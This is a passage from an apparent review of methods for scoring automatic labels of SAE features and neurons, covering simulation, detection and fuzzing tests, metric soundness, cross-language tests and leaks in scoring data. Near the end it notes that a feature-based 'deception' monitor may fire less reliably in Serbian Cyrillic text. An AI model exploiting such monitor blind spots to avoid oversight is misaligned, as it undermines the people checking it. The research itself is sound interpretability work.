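Other papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) does so for both detection and fuzzing. AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen firing passage above a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the scorer rates two firing passages 0.9 and 0.8, and two silent ones 0.7 and 0.2. Every firing passage outranks every silent one, so the AUC is 1. But if the scorer says yes to everything rated above 0.5, it says yes to one of the silent passages, and its balanced accuracy is 0.75. AUC is therefore unaffected by a scorer's general tendency to say yes. When the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC and balanced accuracy are equal.

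Fuzzing uses the same formulas, but the scorer judges marked tokens and should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the label. In one sample question from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the label concerns American football positions, especially the tight end. The scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked, but reject a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though its subject is football.

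Fuzzing measures different things depending on where the wrong marks go. EleutherAI originally put them on random other tokens in passages where the feature does fire, so the scorer couldn't answer from the subject of the passage alone. According to Chen, the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia put them in passages where the feature doesn't fire, so a scorer that only recognises the subject can do well. EleutherAI's version may have been too hard, since the scorer "utterly" failed to spot the wrongly marked passages when the team inspected individual features.

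| Test | Exact token | Type of passage | Strength of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | Partly, through the passage averages | Yes, but with little weight |
| Detection | No | Yes | No |
| Fuzzing | Yes, among the marked tokens | Mainly if the wrong marks are in silent passages | No |

These differences explain some large disagreements between scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". Its label refers to verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 0.9 for fuzzing, because a scorer that sees "is" marked can tell that it fits. It scored 0.43 for detection, below chance, because nearly any sentence might contain such a verb and the label does little to narrow down which sentences count. For the label about web addresses, the fuzzing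 scorer only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text, while the simulation scorer had to decide which parts of each address would make the feature fire, and usually got this wrong.

Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible, since a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label names the right words but not the right contexts.

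### Why false positives go unseen

Using several tests helps less when a label is too broad, because the tests share a weakness. A broad label has false positives, which are texts that it covers but that don't activate the feature. A test can lower the label's score for this only if its non-activating texts are close to the label's subject, and randomly drawn texts rarely are.

The standard example is a neuron in GPT-2 XL that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a label covering every "stop" still scored highly. According to the credits in Bills and colleagues' paper, Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI team, found the neuron and first noticed that the labels were too broad.

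It helps to separate two ways of being right:

precision = correct predictions of firing / all predictions of firing
recall = correct predictions of firing / all actual firings

The label "stop" has excellent recall, because the neuron hardly ever fires on anything else, but poor precision, because most uses of "stop" don't follow "don't" or "can't". EleutherAI contrasts this kind of broad label with one that is too narrow, such as "stop" only after "don't", which would have high precision and poor recall. Gao and colleagues concluded that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, because a broad label will then cover more text on which the feature doesn't fire.

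Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out how easily a bad label can escape. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label says "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.5 if the two years are equally common. OpenAI's simulation score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest firings and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", and the label handles them correctly. Only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If a share p of passages contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five does is

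1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

where the approximation holds for small p. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, this is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the test contains no evidence against the label, and a good scorer could give it a near-perfect score.

A larger test of the same kind doesn't help much. With 100 random silent passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' detection tests, the chance of including the telling case rises to about 10%. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 passages. Even if one of the 100 silent passages contains "2001", this barely changes balanced accuracy. A scorer that follows the label and gets everything else right scores ½ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.995 instead of 1.

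An obvious way to test a label is to find text that it covers and check whether the feature fires on it. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring labels and found them far less accurate than expected from their scores. Another option is to take the passages on which the feature doesn't fire from text that activates similar features.

### A score of 92.5% and a precision of 1.8%

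A label with a good detection score can still have low precision in natural text, even if the test included some false positives. This is because the feature fires on about half the passages in a detection test, but on very few in ordinary text.

In an illustrative case, a feature fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and a scorer given its label accepts 90% of the passages where the feature fires and 5% of the passages where it doesn't. The scorer's balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.95) = 92.5%, which most researchers would consider a strong result.

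If the feature fires in 100 of 100,000 passages of natural text, the scorer accepts 90 of those 100 using the same label. It also accepts 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. The feature fires in only 90 of the 5,085 passages accepted, so someone who used the label to guess where the feature fires would be right about 1.8% of the time that they guessed yes.

To raise that 1.8% precision to 50%, the scorer would have to accept no more than about 0.09% of silent passages. A test with 100 silent passages can't establish a rate that low. Even if the scorer rejected all 100, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, precision would also be about 3%. The test would need thousands of silent passages to tell a precise label from an imprecise one.

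The scorer also makes mistakes, so the label may not be to blame for every wrongly accepted passage. When a feature is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found the same problem with human raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether images contained a given concept. For a concept present in 1% of images, that error rate produces about 15 false positives for every true positive, so even a perfect label would seem to have a precision of 6%.

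### A test for the tests

Huang and colleagues' argument concerns one formula and one way of choosing passages. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked more generally which formulas can catch labels that are too broad or too narrow. They observe that nearly all published tests compute a score from two lists of numbers. The first list gives the activation of a neuron or feature on each input. The second gives the degree to which the label's concept is present in each input, according to human raters, an annotated dataset or a language model. In a simulation test, the second list is the scorer's predictions. When people look at a neuron's strongest inputs and judge whether the label fits them, the score is recall, because nobody looks at any other inputs.

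To show why the choice of function matters, they imagine a neuron that fires on pets. It is shown pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires on the first three. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one is true.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
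| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" get the same precision. Only the correct label, "pet", gets the top intersection-over-union (IoU) score.

Balanced accuracy also works well on these six pictures. It gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5, because "animal" wrongly covers all three pictures on which the neuron is silent. But this neuron fires on half of the pictures, and SAE features fire much more rarely. Suppose we add 2,994 photographs of furniture. "Animal" still wrongly covers the same three pictures, but it now correctly excludes the other 2,994 of the 2,997 silent ones. Its balanced accuracy rises to 0.9995, well above the 0.83 for "dog", while the IoU scores stay the same.

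Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks on a scoring formula. Both start from the correct list of which inputs contain the concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random false positives, as many as there were positive entries, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound formula should score the damaged list lower by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ran both checks on units from vision and language models, in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. A formula passes if the score drops in more than 90% of cases in every version.

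These are the shares of real units for which the score dropped, for some of the 18 formulas they tried:

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
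| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Only the five metrics at the top passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for accepting an input varies. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without subtracting the averages.

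Recall fails the extra-labels test by definition, since false positives don't appear in its formula. Balanced accuracy and AUC do include them, but as a share of all silent inputs. If a feature fires on a share f of inputs and its label is perfect, the extra-labels test makes the label wrong on a share f/(1 − f) of the silent ones. Balanced accuracy then falls from 1 to

1 − f / [2(1 − f)]

The drop is about 0.056 if the feature fires on 10% of inputs, 0.005 if it fires on 1%, and 0.0005 if it fires on 0.1%, which is too small to pass the test. AUC with yes-or-no answers drops by the same amounts. Most SAE features are rarer still, so the standard detection and fuzzing scores are weakest on the features that researchers label most often. The formulas that pass compare false positives with the number of firings. In the same test, IoU falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67 however rare the feature is,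 and correlation falls to about 0.71 for a rare one.

The simulation score can miss false positives even though it is a correlation, because OpenAI's tests drew half of their passages from those where the feature fired most strongly, a practice called top-and-random sampling. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Including so many of the strongest firings makes the result depend mostly on recall, and the few random inputs are unlikely to include any false positives.

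Testers can correct for biased sampling by weighting each input. If an input was 500 times as likely to enter the test as it would have been in a uniform sample, it should count for 1/500 as much. The study of human raters used this method, known as importance sampling. The researchers used a vision model that needs little compute to guess which images contained the concept, then favoured those images when choosing which to show people. They needed only around a thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling to get about the same accuracy. Weights alone wouldn't fix a ten-passage test, because if none of the passages contains "2001", the test has no data on how the neuron responds to it.

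### What a sound formula leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, even though adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change its score considerably. They also compared how well formulas ranked the correct label above wrong ones for neurons with known meanings. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.66 for correlation with top-and-random sampling. Most of these neurons were in a model's final layer, where each one stands for a known class, and they may not be typical of features elsewhere.

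A single number from a sound formula also doesn't show what is wrong with a label. A label that covers every firing plus an equal number of silent texts gets the same F1 and IoU as one that covers half of the firings and no silent texts. For a rare feature, both labels also get a correlation of about 0.71. A reader who wants to know whether a label singles out its feature needs to tell these two mistakes apart, which requires precision and recall as well as the combined score. None of these formulas measures how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues devised a separate intervention score for that.

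The checks also assume a correct list of which inputs contain the concept and enough inputs to compute the score accurately. Real tests have neither. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores for the same features changed when they varied parts of the procedure that ought not to matter, using SAEs for two language models. They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

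ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score relative to the others. When the researchers changed only the random draw of firing examples, the ICC for simulation was about zero for both models, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. With ICCs this low, choosing features by their scores on one draw is close to choosing at random. This doesn't prove that every score was badly wrong, because the ICC can also be low when features don't differ much in how well their labels work.

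Simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable when labels were paraphrased, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing scores were much less stable, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27, so a good part of a fuzzing score may reflect the label's wording rather than its meaning.

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they studied only whether scores are consistent, and a consistent score can still be wrong. If a tester scored the label "stop" on 20 fresh draws, each with five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, the label would probably do well on nearly all of them, because hardly any draws would include a "stop" that doesn't activate the neuron.

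## Do labels predict when a feature fires on new text?

Someone who relies on a feature's label wants to know whether the feature will fire on a particular text. The most direct way to check the label is therefore to find or write text that fits it, run the model on that text, and look at the feature's activations.

### Three hundred labels, read literally

In 2023, Huang and colleagues made an early check of this kind on the GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had labelled for OpenAI. They treated a label's meaning as a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003", for example, covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with "the year before 2002" and any other phrase that refers to one of those years. They counted a label as correct if the neuron's activation was above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it.

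The set of text that fits a label is infinite, so Huang and colleagues tested a sample. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. If the neuron did not fire on the listed word or phrase, they counted a false positive. To find firings that the label missed, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the label.

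They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the firings (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons from the same layer got an F1 of 0.00, so the real labels carry information. But the sampled labels came from the highest-scoring 0.6% of OpenAI's labels, and a reader who trusted them would often have been wrong.

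Within this group, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so the simulation score didn't help in choosing among these high-scoring labels. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak, so a label scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.1.

The precision and recall figures also depend on how the test was scored and which sentences it included. Every word on GPT-3.5's list counts equally, so a colour label is penalised as much when its neuron doesn't fire on "magenta" as when it doesn't fire on "red", a far more common word. Any activation above zero counts as firing, but OpenAI's explainer had seen only the strongest activations, which probably lowered recall. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues left out sentences where it was unclear whether the label applied, so the labels weren't tested on their vaguest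 cases.

They also tested groups of neurons by training a simple linear classifier to predict from the activations whether a text fitted the label. F1 rose to 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the label being tested, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so using labels to choose the neurons hardly helped at that group size.

### One missing word, two kinds of error

A neuron with a label about four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". Another, whose label described the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. Labels about spelling or word form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

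Some of the errors had a clear cause. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the day names it didn't fire on had no "on" before them. Because the label left out the preposition, it predicted some firings that didn't happen and missed others that did. An explainer shown mostly phrases like "on Wednesday" would have had little evidence that the "on" mattered.

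Some labels also missed firings on the opposite of what they named. Huang and colleagues found at least six such cases when they inspected 100 labels with missed firings. For example, a neuron for "below" also fired on "above". To test the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they built pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a minor or a major turning point in someone's life. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly for both versions, so a label about the size of a change would have been more accurate.

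Most missed firings were on text that was unrelated to the label but formed its own coherent group, as expected from a polysemantic neuron. SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, so a recall of 0.50 may be too pessimistic for SAE features. The missing "on" is a different kind of mistake, and the way SAEs work does not rule it out.

### What does "related to" cover?

If a label's wording is ambiguous, so is the set of strings it describes. Even "between 2000 and 2003" could include or exclude the end years. Huang and colleagues assumed that it includes them and commented that labels "often need their own explanations".

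OpenAI's labels often name a general concept and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether this label predicts firing on a question mark. Suppose a neuron fires on every period and nothing else, and a test contains equal numbers of periods, question marks and exclamation marks. The same label then has a precision of 1 if it is read as covering only periods, and 0.33 if it is read as covering all sentence-ending punctuation.

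More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One of them is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. A reader could ask a human annotator which was meant, but can't do that with an automatic label. In a scoring test, the scorer has to choose an interpretation, which may differ from the reader's.

Models disagree about borderline cases. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how clearly a label's concept was present in a passage, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, and only 45% of those it rated as partly containing it.

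Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in something more exact than English, such as a programming language. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal experiment of this kind. Language models turned the labels of some SAE features into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a text either matches or doesn't. The experiment then measured precision and recall against the matches. About half of the features had an F1 of 99.5% or more, and the labels of the other half were too broad, to varying degrees. This is much better than the result for GPT-2's neurons, but a label such as "expressions of regret" has no obvious search pattern. Regular expressions suit labels about particular words and forms, which were also the more precise ones in Huang and colleagues' test.

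The same paper gives an example of an error that no test on the original corpus can reveal. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears in the corpus without "Hello" before it. The explainer will probably write "Tom" as the label, which will get a perfect score on that corpus. The mistake can be found only by testing the label on other text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

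### The feature labelled "belt"

Puri and colleagues, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, test labels in both directions, from the label to new text and from the feature's activations back to the label. Their framework, FADE, has four measures, of which three concern when a feature fires. (The fourth concerns its effect on the model's output.)

Clarity is the measure that starts from the label. A language model writes texts that fit it, and Puri and colleagues compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random passages of ordinary text. If p is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random one, then

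clarity = |2p − 1|

A label has a clarity of 0.8 if its texts activate the neuron more strongly than the other text in 90% of the pairs, and a clarity of 0 if they do so in half of them. Clarity is an absolute value, so a neuron whose activation reliably falls when the concept is present also scores well.

To measure responsiveness, Puri and colleagues choose passages of ordinary text across a range of activation strengths, including the strongest. A language model rates the label's concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each passage. The researchers drop the partly present group and apply the same formula to the other two.

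Purity uses the same rated passages and measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept alone. Going down the list from the strongest activation, it averages the share of passages so far that contain the concept:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

Here pⱼ is that share at activation threshold j, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages found by that threshold. Puri and colleagues call these precision and recall, but they treat the feature as a detector of the concept, while Huang and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the feature. Precision in one paper therefore corresponds to recall in the other. Low purity means that the feature fires strongly on text the label doesn't cover, which Huang and colleagues would count as low recall.

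One SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B shows why both directions matter. It fires on the expression "under someone's belt", and its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because passages that strongly activate the feature contain the word. Clarity was low because a model that writes sentences from the label will mostly write about belts as clothing, and the feature doesn't fire on those sentences. Another feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. A third has low purity because its label captures the main meaning but leaves out others.

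Puri and colleagues then checked whether labels with high simulation scores avoid such failures. They took 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, labeled by an explainer that other researchers had trained on labels with high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. This is stronger evidence against the score than Huang and colleagues' correlation of −0.1, because the comparison isn't limited to high-scoring labels. Puri and colleagues' own labels had slightly lower clarity but much better responsiveness and purity, which they attribute to the other explainer's training.

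They also compared neurons in Gemma 2 2B with SAE features from the same layer. The averages were:

| Features | Labels from | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
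| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

With 16,000 features, the SAE does better than the neurons on the two measures that start from activations and worse on clarity. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like the "belt" one, whose labels come close to the right concept but aren't precise enough for anyone to write text that activates the feature. The larger SAE does worse on all three measures, and clarity falls the most. For a single feature, a clarity of 0.29 would mean that text written to fit the label beat random text in about 65% of pairs, where a useless label would manage 50%. (Neuronpedia has since replaced many of its Gemma 2 labels.)

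Paulo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SAE size and neurons. In their tests, SAEs with more features had better labels, and SAE features scored far above neurons. The two groups used different models and explainers, so the disagreement may have several causes. One likely cause is the choice of passages where the feature doesn't fire, which Paulo and colleagues picked at random. Broad labels are probably a bigger problem in larger SAEs, and random passages rarely expose them, while text written from the label often does.

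Using a stronger explainer and showing it more passages both help somewhat. Clarity for the smaller SAE rose from 0.39 with the weakest explainer, Llama 3.2 1B, to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

A well-worded label can still have low clarity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a similar test that doesn't use a label. A language model receives 15 passages on which a feature fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly, and writes ten new passages like them. The score is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. Some features whose examples look easy to interpret get moderate or low scores. For these features, the visible pattern in the examples isn't enough to make the feature fire, so even a label that described the pattern perfectly would produce false positives.

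### Strong examples and typical ones

Paulo and colleagues showed with features for buffers and food that the same explainer can write a better or worse label depending on which firings it is given. To find out which choice works better in general, they labelled more than 500 features under several sampling schemes. They sorted each feature's firings by strength into ten equal groups, and tested every label on ten passages from each group and 100 where the feature did not fire.

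Labels based on the strongest firings were narrower. They were better at rejecting silent passages but worse at recognising firings outside the top group, especially the weakest. Labels based on the whole range also became less accurate as firings weakened, but more slowly, and on average they scored higher for both detection and fuzzing. It made little difference whether the examples came at random from all firings or in fixed numbers from each group. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on strong firings, which was common practice, would have hidden the weakness of the narrow labels.

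The advantage of wide sampling is less certain than the averages suggest, because the silent passages were chosen at random. In a made-up example, a narrow label matches 60% of firing passages and 1% of silent ones, while a broad label matches 85% and 6%. The broad label has the higher balanced accuracy, 89.5% against 79.5%. But if the feature fires on only one passage in 1,000, predictions of firing will be right 5.7% of the time with the narrow label and 1.4% with the broad one. The broad label is still better for catching every firing, but the narrow one is better for learning what a strong firing means.

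A reader can partly allow for this if they know how the explainer got its examples. One Neuronpedia explainer receives text around each feature's strongest firings, so it will tend to produce narrow labels. If it labels a feature "browser developer tools", the label is best read as describing what makes the feature fire strongly. It is a much poorer guide to why the same feature fires weakly in the middle of a transcript.

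### Looking for near misses

Neither way of sampling firings shows the explainer where the pattern stops. The explainer also needs near misses, texts that resemble the firing ones but don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for them among texts that activate features with nearby directions in the SAE. They cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

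Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that existing labels are often too broad and often fail to account for features with more than one meaning. To try to prove a label wrong, their method searches for sentences that closely resemble those that make the feature fire, but on which it stays inactive. They also replace the usual single phrase with a structured label made of several components, which an explainer refines step by step along a tree of candidates. They report that both changes improved the labels, and that testing labels on these similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

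The "belt" feature shows how much near misses could change a score. In a detection test with 50 firing passages and 50 random silent ones, the label "belt" should score close to 100%, since few random passages mention a belt of any kind. If the 50 silent passages are instead about leather belts, seat belts and the asteroid belt, a scorer that follows the label will predict that the feature fires on all of them, and balanced accuracy drops to 50%. If half of the silent passages are near misses, it is 75%. The score depends on how many near misses the test contains and how close they are, so it is good for comparing two labels for the same feature but not for estimating how often a label will be wrong in ordinary text. Once an explainer has used a set of near misses to revise a label, the revised label needs to be tested on a fresh set.

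Near misses matter most for ambitious labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examine features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by choosing those that separate reasoning from other text, but a feature that responds only to the verbal cues in written reasoning would also pass this selection. A simplified mathematical analysis in the paper suggests that this is a real risk, because the pressure towards sparsity can lead an SAE to keep simple, stable correlates of a behaviour and suppress the more varied remainder. The researchers propose inserting tokens into text to test whether they are enough to make the feature fire, and using a language model to search for counterexamples. If a few inserted words can make a "reasoning" feature fire on a passage that contains no reasoning, its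 label has a serious false positive that a reader would be unlikely to guess from the firing examples.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

A near miss is similar in form to the firing text but different in meaning. A test can also keep the meaning and change the form. Puri and colleagues suspect that this would reveal another bias: a model may describe a feature that responds to a concept in English as representing the concept in general, though it would mention the language if the feature responded to that concept in Russian, for example.

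In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels on sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning.

Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's and travel texts. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each one, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected some, including 29% of the Serbian ones. Karne ran the sentences and paraphrases through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features of a 16,384-feature SAE fired on the last token of each.

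To find features that respond to content, Karne kept those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably tracks something in the meaning. The sets of features that fired on the two texts overlapped by 0.39 on average, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then looked up the features' labels on Neuronpedia at four layers, and used a language model to discard any about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 feature-sentence pairs at each layer. In one pair, the feature is labelled "Olympic athletes" and the sentence is about a visually impaired Polish skier.

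If a label like that describes content, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which it doesn't:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
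| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions is 30.1%, about twice the Russian rate and about four times the English rate. The gap between Serbian and English at this layer is the largest in the table. At layer 16, the Serbian average is only 1.4 times the English rate. The features still miss Serbian versions far less often than unrelated sentences, which they missed between 77% and 96% of the time.

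The pattern also appeared in smaller models. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 12B, the miss rates were 10.0% for English and 32.6% for Serbian. In Gemma 3 1B they were 5.9% and 53.8%, a ninefold difference, though with a wide margin of error.

Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds because of how the features were selected. Every feature in the pool had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of those same texts, so the features were more likely to fire on them too. The selection therefore lowered the miss rates for English and Russian but not for Serbian. If Karne had selected features that fired on Serbian sentences, the gap would presumably have been smaller and might have reversed.

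This doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, since neither version of the Serbian text was used in the selection. At layer 16, the miss rates are practically equal. At layer 53, the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.48. The higher Cyrillic rate is a little surprising, because the Russian paraphrases used in the selection were in Cyrillic. The "Olympic athletes" feature fired on the sentence about the skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian with Latin letters, but not in Serbian with Cyrillic letters.

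Karne tentatively attributes the differences in miss rate to how much of each kind of text the model saw in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public crawl of the web, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is probably in Latin letters. The miss rates follow the same order. Another possible explanation is that the model splits the Cyrillic text into about 15% more tokens. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two versions' active features overlapped overall, but did not run the same check on the miss rates.

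It's harder to tell how much of this is due to faulty labels. Their wording affects the calculation only through the filter that discards labels about form, and removing that filter made no clear difference to the results. Labels by Claude Sonnet and by Gemini gave nearly the same ratios between the alphabets, but this would have happened even if many of the labels had been wrong. The measurements are therefore mainly about the features, and they are evidence against a label only if we assume that it correctly names what made the feature fire in English and Russian.

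Karne checked that assumption by hand for 60 of the misses. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but its concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences the feature had missed. One published miss pairs the label "emergency preparedness" with a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. A reader of that label wouldn't have expected the feature to fire on the sentence in any language. The feature fired on three versions anyway, which the label failed to predict, and its failure to fire on the Cyrillic version is consistent with the label. The check was small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which alphabet had failed, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 46% to 70%. The result still suggests that many of the misses reflect labels that were incomplete from the start.

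Karne's method also checks only the last token. If a feature fired on the Serbian word for "skier" and was silent again by the end of the sentence, the method would count a miss, though most readers would say that the label had worked. A broader feature might also fire in place of the one that didn't, so the model may still have represented the content.

These reservations apply less to the practical risk Karne has in mind. Someone who monitors a model through a feature labelled "deception" usually sets an alarm on that feature alone. If the feature fires less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic, so will the alarm, and neither the label nor a test in English would reveal this. Karne suggests drawing the explainer's examples from several languages, or flagging features that fire inconsistently across translations, but has not tried either.

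## Can a score be earned without reading the label?

A scoring test measures the quality of a label only if the scorer needs the label to do well. Suppose the passages on which a feature fires differ from those on which it doesn't in some way unrelated to content, such as where the marks fall. A scorer could then get most answers right without reading the label, and a good score would be weak evidence that the label is accurate.

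In October 2026, Chen looked for such giveaways in the scoring data of four public pipelines and found them in three. Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it uses only the construction of the test (each token's position, whether it is marked, and which passage it belongs to) and not the label or the text.

### The ninth token

The largest set of stored results that Chen found is Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for one SAE on GPT-2 Small. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, and nearly all the passages are 17 tokens long. Neuronpedia cuts each firing passage around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is normally the ninth, in the centre. In a random sample of 500 features, this was true of 91.3% of the firing passages.

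The marks then reveal which passages made the feature fire. In a firing passage, the pipeline marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, which always includes the strongest one. A silent passage has no such tokens, so the pipeline marks random positions instead. But it resets its random number generator each time, so the marks on a feature's silent passages fall in the same places, and the ninth token is almost never marked.

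A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore gets nearly everything right, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored tests of the 500 features. The language models that read the label and the passages averaged 0.838 on the same tests (0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B).

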